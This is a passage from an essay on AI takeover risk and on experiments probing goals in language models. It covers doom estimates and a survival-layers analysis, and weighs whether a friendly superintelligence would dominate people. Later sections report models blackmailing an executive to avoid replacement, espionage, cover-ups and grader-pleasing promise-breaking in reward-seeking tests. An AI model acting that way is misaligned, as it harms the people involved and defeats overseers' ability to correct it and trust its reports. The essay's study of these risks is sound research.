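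Small changes in the inputs change the total substantially. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. People who reviewed the report for Carlsmith used the same six premises, and their totals differed far more. David Thorstad's was far below one in a million, and Soares's was more than three in four.

Yudkowsky has criticized this way of estimating as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. People also tend to forget that they should estimate each probability as if the earlier stages had already happened. For example, in a world where badly aimed systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, many present assumptions about human competence would have proved wrong. The chain also leaves out other routes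 to the same result, such as the slow loss of influence, which does not depend on unintended power-seeking.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities gives the right probability for that route if all six are right. The criticism is that people are bad at estimating such probabilities, and that their errors may tend to make the product too low.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough.

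The first layer is a technical plateau, in which nobody can build extremely powerful AI because the science proves too difficult. Cappelen and colleagues reply that disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level machines in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough.

Humanity could also ban AI research, which Cappelen and colleagues call a cultural plateau. The ban would have to last, and every country would have to join even though each would gain by cheating. They think an accident might persuade people, as the one at Three Mile Island turned Americans against nuclear power. A safety measure that prevents a moderate accident may therefore also prevent the ban that would have followed, leaving people unprepared for a worse system later. They do not recommend causing accidents, but they want people to be ready to use any that occur.

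In the alignment layer, powerful machines exist but have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. They might not love people, but care only about mathematics or fly off into space. But companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors, and if one set of machines harmlessly left the Earth, the companies would build others that stayed.

The last layer is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous machines. This is difficult to sustain because even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years would be about 63%.

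Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. Their table includes these examples:

| Chance that each layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
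| **Humanity does not survive** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

They conclude that an optimist must be very confident about particular layers. To put the total risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an even chance must think that alignment or oversight would work at least nine times in ten. These totals can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and his stop at 2070.

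Dung, a philosopher who commented on the paper, points out that this method overestimates the chance of doom if it leaves out a way to survive, whereas Carlsmith's underestimates it if it leaves out a route to disaster. He suggests using arguments like Carlsmith's to set a lower bound on that chance and survival stories to set an upper one. This is good advice, although bounds based on guesses can be wrong.

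Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman machines, none strong enough to defeat the rest. Such a world might be safe for the same reason that no single person has destroyed humanity so far. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their figure is an upper bound, though they doubt it is much too high. They offer a simple model of why many machines might be safer than one. Suppose each machine has a 20% chance of having goals compatible with ours. If there is only one machine, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 20% of them will have compatible goals, and humanity survives with roughly that share of the world's resources. The advantage disappears if the machines fight, or if the hostile ones can kill people before the friendly ones can stop them.

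In another commentary, *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that any such estimate also suffers from uncertainty about what the options and possible outcomes are, which more careful arithmetic cannot remove.

The answer also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and lastingly, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count political rule by machines as a failure to survive if it leaves people largely free in their personal lives.

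## Whether rule by a friendly superintelligence would be good for humanity

The best-known description of life under a friendly machine is a sentence attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." It appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at Stanford. Minsky is discussing a computer there that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to value its own efficiency above its ethical instructions.

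Minsky may never have made the remark about pets. In a study of early AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) collected accounts of Minsky's angry reaction to the article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him, and later said that one of them, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". But Muehlhauser found no denial that mentions the remark about pets, and he could not find the rebuttal itself. American Heritage (2001) later gave a nearly opposite version of the remark, in which Minsky predicted in the 1960s that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

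Some people like the prospect. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether he is right. People board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking in which everyone was freed after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, they have a reason not to build one, however likely it is to be friendly, unless the alternatives are worse.

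### Proposals for a benign machine

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people were better informed. In his simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him. If Fred knew the facts, he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's "volition".

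The machine would estimate everyone's volition, meaning what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be, and had matured further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. If the machine found that Fred's real motive was hatred, and that he believed hatred never justifies killing, it would leave the killing out of his volition. It would then look for wishes that people's volitions share, though a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

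Yudkowsky wanted the machine to require much more agreement before doing something than before preventing something. Suppose our distant, wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecake, but not filling their lives with it. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

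This is a good answer to the problem of machines that follow instructions too literally, but it is less satisfactory when a living person objects. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too eager to interfere. He does not apply this rule to the machine, which might have a complete record of Fred's brain and might well guess better than a person would. But Fred cannot tell whether the machine has understood him or made a mistake, and if it is wrong, his protest may be the only sign of it.

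The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan was far beyond any foreseeable science and suggested a temporary substitute. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would watch the whole world through surveillance systems and control many robots. It would help abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and it would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly increasing its intelligence, and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to give up control within 200 years.

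Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor this and prevent disasters.
4. An AI nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

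The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. This seems right about the nanny's goals, since robots all over the world would enforce any mistake in them. Goertzel's safeguard was to make the nanny open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

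His list of goals also has two consequences he does not discuss. The nanny must prevent any technology that threatens its work, which gives it a reason to stop people from building an off switch. And at the end of the 200 years, it has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, so people would not regain control.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead make it care about them. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas. Hinton expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He said the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled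 by her baby". He thought most machines with a maternal instinct would choose to keep it, because they would not want people to die.

That last step takes Nick Bostrom's argument that machines will resist changes to their goals and applies it to a goal that favours people. But developers would first have to make a machine care about people, and Hinton did not say how. Maternal care evolved through natural selection over millions of years, and mothers mostly direct it at their own young. Hinton's claim also covers only "most" machines, and a single exception could do a great deal of harm.

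A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night but has no say in where the family lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

### Freedom under a kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous, because people would no longer be free. Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political thought. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want, whereas on a more familiar view it is enough that nobody does stop them. By Pettit's standard, a horse is not free when its rider drops the reins, because it goes where it likes only for as long as the rider allows it.

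Pettit calls this kind of power domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it

1. can interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other party would otherwise be able to make.

Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases and nothing forces it to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax interferes with people's choices, but in a well-run democracy it is not arbitrary, because citizens can challenge it.

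Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would still be a dictator even if, as a defender of friendly AI might say, it interfered only for people's good. Its benevolence would affect how it used its power, but people would remain at its mercy, because they could do nothing if it changed its mind or misjudged what was good for them.

On this view, people can be subject to power and still be free if that power is "hostage to reason". Rulers have to listen to the people they govern and justify their decisions in terms those people accept. If people are not convinced, they must be able to stop the rulers, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Even if a friendly machine consulted everyone and carried out whatever they decided, its power would not be hostage to reason, because people could not stop it if it no longer listened. Sparrow points out that writers on friendly AI already assume people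 could not stop it. They worry about the machine's motives because they expect it to be too powerful to control.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. People could not have this relationship with a superintelligence. They would have an incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. Sparrow thinks many women and employees will recognise this from living or working under someone with power over them.

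The test assumes that people usually know whether someone dominates them, which is doubtful here. After generations of excellent treatment, people might feel entirely at ease with the machine. They would still be dominated under Pettit's definition, so that definition supports Sparrow's conclusion better than the test does.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research risks producing a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

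### Whether the lost freedom would matter

Luck sets out Sparrow's reasoning as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument therefore seems committed to hoping there is no God. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, including some who do not believe in God.

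Luck agrees that God and a friendly superintelligence would both dominate us, but rejects the first premise, at least if it means that we should want to be as free as possible. Luck imagines a future in which a friendly superintelligence makes humanity rich, and people become decadent and decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxury. If the machine can never act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops the attack. The machine that can act against human interests dominates people but produces the better outcome. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to.

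As a more ordinary example, Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing it entirely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

The comparison with God is less damaging to Sparrow's argument than it first appears. Some people accept that God's existence would be unwelcome. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he did not want there to be a God. Sparrow could also reply that God is good by definition, so people who hope God exists are hoping for a ruler who cannot go wrong. A machine's goodness would depend on how well a company had trained it, and people might discover a defect only after losing the power to correct it.

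The story about the aliens shows that freedom is not all that matters. But people can usually prevent serious wrongs without an unchecked ruler. Police can stop a terrorist, and courts and voters can restrain the police. Luck's case is unusual because humanity as a whole is the wrongdoer, so human courts and voters would be no help. Such cases would be rare, but people would live under the machine's unchecked power every day.

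Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they seem to. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become its pets. Both views therefore allow for weighing freedom against other goods, which people would do differently. Someone dying of a disease that the machine could cure has a strong reason to accept its rule, while a healthy citizen of a decent democracy has much less to gain. But they could not choose separately, because the machine would rule everyone.

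### A machine that could not want to harm people

Sparrow thinks that a superintelligence guaranteed never to want to harm anyone would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He argues that people would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. If the machine's idea of human interests was wrong, making its motives unchangeable would also make the mistake permanent.

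Luck answers Sparrow's doubt about agency well by pointing out that most people are unable to form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's other two doubts remain.

But Sparrow may concede too much by saying that such a machine would leave people free. In later work, which Luck quotes, Pettit explains arbitrary interference as interference that the person affected does not control. A machine that could not want to harm anyone might still ban mountaineering to save climbers' lives, much as the humanoids ban dangerous sports in "With Folded Hands", and the climbers would have no say. To be free in Pettit's sense, people would need a machine that could not overrule them, but a machine that always stopped when told to would not be ruling them. So if Pettit is right about freedom, no superintelligence, however kind, could rule people and leave them free.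 It would also matter who could stop the machine, because if only its makers could, they would dominate everyone else.

One objection is that Pettit's standard is impossibly strict. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that enough people could always join together to overpower anyone. If the mere ability to interfere removes freedom, nobody has ever been free, and a superintelligence would have no freedom to take away. Republicans can answer that people who have not formed a group are not a collective agent and cannot decide together to interfere with anyone. Even a general planning a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey. A superintelligence that controlled its own robots would already be an agent and would need nobody's cooperation, so republicans can say that it dominates people without saying that one's neighbours do.

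### Whether an indifferent machine would trade with people

Samuel Butler expected machines to look after people because they would need human labour. In a more recent version of this argument, a machine that does not care about people might spare them because it gains more from trade than from war. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, make this case in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They argue that people and machines with conflicting goals would each have a reason to attack first. This table illustrates the problem with invented numbers, giving the people's payoff first and the machine's second.

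| | Machine keeps the peace | Machine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think that only a right not to be harmed, like the one the law gives some animals, would do little to prevent war. With economic rights, an AI system could earn money and rely on people's promises, so it would have something to lose from a war. For example, if trade adds 3 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, bringing it to 6, and attacking a peaceful partner yields only 4, peace can last. But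 a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

A machine could gain from trading with people even if it was better than them at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or carry out 20 inspections in an hour, while a person can write one program or carry out one inspection. The machine gives up five programs for each inspection it carries out, but the person gives up only one, so the person has what economists call a comparative advantage in inspections. If the machine gives the person three programs in exchange for an inspection, each ends up two programs better off.

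In a 2024 essay on whether superintelligences would spare Earth a little sunlight, Yudkowsky replied that comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking everything the other side has. People need land and energy to live, and a machine could use both. Suppose the resources that keep the person alive for an hour could instead power a tenth of a machine for an hour. The machine could use them to write ten programs, five times what it saves by trading for the inspection. It would then do better to take the person's resources, provided that it could take them easily.

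The trade argument therefore works best while each side could still do the other serious damage. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with machines with roughly human-level abilities, and their proposal is promising for that period. If a superintelligence had a decisive strategic advantage, attacking might be worth 10 to it instead of 4, and trade worth 6 would no longer be enough to prevent an attack. Economic rights might help it gain that advantage by letting it legally accumulate wealth and influence.

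Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post that machines might leave people alone because they would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and might respect human property as part of the same system. The example of European settlers in America gives some reason to doubt this, since they enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

A machine might also spare people because doing so would require giving up so little. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine could leave Earth its share and still capture nearly all of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, for $77, about the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault would not send the money just because he could easily afford it, but he does give to things he cares about.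 His family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people could be enough for a machine to spare them, and that machines might acquire some from human data. Nate Soares doubts that a machine's concern would take the form of leaving people alive and well. A strictly indifferent machine, with no concern for people at all, would have no reason to give up the sunlight unless people could still offer it something or threaten it.

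### Welcoming a successor

Some people think humanity should not try to stay in charge. The 1970 *Life* article, which Minsky accused of inventing quotations, ends by quoting the computer scientist Ross Quillian, who hoped that people and machines could collaborate. If they could not, he said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Hans Moravec later called the machines humanity's children. Goertzel describes a similar view, which the AI researcher Hugo de Garis calls "Cosmist". A Cosmist asks why we should regret making way for our successors if they would be more intelligent and creative than we are, and perhaps more conscious and ethical. De Garis does not think people could keep up by merging with machines, because the human part of the combined mind would soon be too small to matter.

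The most prominent defender of this view today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has argued that succession is inevitable. He reasons that no authority speaks for humanity as a whole or can impose one plan on it, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can regard these beings as their offspring and take pride in them, and should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

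Succession could be inevitable, as Sutton argues, without being good. Everyone alive today will die, but they still have reason to look after their health. His argument also doesn't determine which machines would take over. It would apply equally to a paperclip maximiser, which few people would be proud to have as a descendant. Daniel Faggella, who writes and organises meetings about AI, responds to this problem by asking what would make a successor "worthy". He wants it to be conscious and to keep expanding what life can do. But there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, so people who tried to choose a worthy successor could still end up with I. J. Good's "zombie world".

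The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful moral case in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argues that we have a strong reason to give future generations much better lives if we can do so without sacrificing much ourselves. He concludes that if artificial beings could have much better lives than humans, we should arrange for them to take our place. In principle, people could do this without killing anyone, by having fewer children. But existing people would still lose a great deal, since many of them want children and care about what happens to their countries, languages and traditions.

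Bernard Williams raised a different kind of objection in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who want to manage human affairs for everyone's good and may conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the right question to ask a person who wanted to help them would be "Which side are you on?" He thought it was a mistake to compare siding with humans to racism, as supporters of succession often do when they call it speciesism. In his view, the universe has no point of view from which humans or machines matter more, so people who judge the future by human concerns are not overlooking one. Machines' interests could still count, but people can recognise a machine as more intelligent than they are, and even as better, without being obliged to give up their place to it.

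## What experiments show about self-direction in trained AI systems

Whether a ruling machine would be kind or cruel matters only if it has goals its makers do not control. For a long time people could discuss this only by imagining such machines, but researchers can now test trained language models by asking what they prefer, watching what they do, or changing their beliefs to see whether their behaviour changes.

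None of these methods directly shows what a model's goals are. A model that blackmails someone may be trying to survive, repeating a pattern from its training data, or following an instruction in a way nobody foresaw.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

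A model that prefers a parrot to a kitten, a kitten to $50 and $50 to a parrot can't rank the three, because its preferences form a cycle. A model answering at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and used the formula

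P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average value of 1, the kitten has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as an agent that maximises expected value would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

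Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But these figures come from a calculation, and the model might deny such a preference if someone asked it outright. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

value of N lives = a ln N + b

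and looked for the numbers of lives at which two curves reached the same value. For example, if a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, ten American lives are worth one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The exchange rate therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the model's answers.

In the paper's experiments, larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, though a few capable models did not. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Bostrom's argument that machines would protect their goals predicts this second result, but according to the paper, the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

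The main alternative explanation is that the models learned a consistent ranking from human writing, where most people prefer a pet to a plague. The models' values grew more alike as the models grew larger, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. That would explain where the preferences came from, but people also get many of their preferences from other people. It is unclear whether the preferences guide the models' actions. A restaurant guide can rank hundreds of restaurants consistently without acting on the ranking. The question about the museum fire comes closer to a decision, but the model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

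### What agents do when they have no task

If models had strong goals of their own, they might pursue them when given no other task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. Each agent received the instruction, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, and it worked through ten cycles, starting each new cycle with its notes from the previous one.

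Seven of the 18 agents gave themselves projects. One, running on OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find food, invented a search algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code. Four other agents ran experiments on themselves. One of these, running on Google's Gemini, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

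What the agents produced depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

Szeider thinks these habits probably come from training data. The instructions may have contributed, since they also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is a kind of task. Szeider also ran the models on settings that make their output less random, which would make repeated runs more alike. Those settings can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

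The agents did not try to gain power, which is mildly reassuring because they could have asked the operator for more tools or more time. But they had few ways to gain power, and ten cycles is a short test. The argument for instrumental goals also predicts power-seeking mainly in agents that already have a goal, since an agent with no lasting project has little use for power.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a less formal experiment in which a model influenced its own training. A small Chinese model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions, many of them about itself, and then scored its own answers from 0 to 9. Training reinforced the answers it scored highly. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different, although they began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order. A model with settled goals might have steered every run the same way. Some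 versions claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one gave itself full marks for saying that its answer deserved them. Zhong calls this a toy project, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Whether errors follow a wrong goal

To take over the world, a machine would have to pursue the same unwanted goal through a great many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of current models look like that. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt has a consistent error, or bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is variance. They used the standard decomposition

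error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if every mistake is random.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became less consistent across attempts as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

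On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

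Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is good evidence against assuming that a more intelligent machine is automatically more single-minded. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random (the variance), and that share can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If total error falls from 100 units, of which 40 are variance, to 10 units, of which 7 are variance, incoherence rises from 40% to 70% even though the variance falls by more than four fifths.

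Averaging ten independent attempts also cuts variance to a tenth but leaves bias unchanged. An agent usually cannot undo an action in the world and try again, but a group of agents could compare plans before acting, so many copies of an incoherent model might together be fairly coherent.

The paper's most important limitation is that its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. A model whose only goal was a high score would also have looked well-behaved in most of these tests, because right answers earned the high scores.

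### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms and a reason to do harm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it, and that the executive is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. According to *Teaching Claude why*, a later Anthropic post, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

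Anthropic varied the reason a model might have for doing harm. In some versions of the experiment, the model faced replacement. In others it didn't, but the company had adopted aims that conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Either reason alone led some models to misbehave. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic writes that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to engage in harmful behavior, including corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributes this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

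The versions with a conflict of goals are more informative for the Frankenstein scenario. In them, the model had no need to protect itself and humans had supplied its goal, yet it pursued that goal in a harmful way that nobody had told it to use. Such behaviour can therefore be explained without a survival instinct.

Critics object that the scenes were contrived. Anthropic had closed off most of the harmless options and given the model a damaging secret along with a threat. Language models learn from stories, in which such secrets usually get used, so the model may have been continuing a familiar plot. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

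This objection is right that a 96% rate in a scene built to tempt the model cannot be used to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary offices. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the result, because if a model runs a real email account and continues the story there, the victim gets the same message whether or not the model wanted anything.

AI systems have since also behaved harmfully outside invented scenes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of research at Anthropic, says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents make it harder to attribute harmful choices to the fictional setting, though they do not show that the models wanted to survive.

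### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader usually scores a model's work. A model can score well by learning to do what its users and developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so watching them during that time does not show which kind the training produced.

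*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its users. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code without any reminder of these preferences. If each copy used the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was seeking reward.

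Researchers first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but it did poorly with the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. These versions had no safety training and were not the product customers used. On average across 14 tests, versions from later stages sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law.

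One coding task tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, which it needed to finish the task. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
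|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It kept its word when it thought honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly cared only about finishing the task. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

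Reward-seeking explains the increase better than an improved ability to absorb the documents. If the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, they should also have reacted more strongly to those that set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, but those reactions changed comparatively little. However, the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests.

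The effect may also be specific to certain kinds of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it deserves less weight than the original study, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

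### Why such a trait might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many settings.

Varied training can favor reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If training lasts 10,000 rounds, such a trick can earn reward in about 1,000 of them when there are ten kinds of task, but in only ten when there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every round, however many kinds there are. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

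This would be a problem for AI companies, which vary their training to make models more generally useful. But doing what people intend is also a general strategy, and it earns less reward than pleasing the grader only when the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour. The theory therefore gives developers reason to fix their graders as well as to worry about varied training.

### Cheating and reward-seeking

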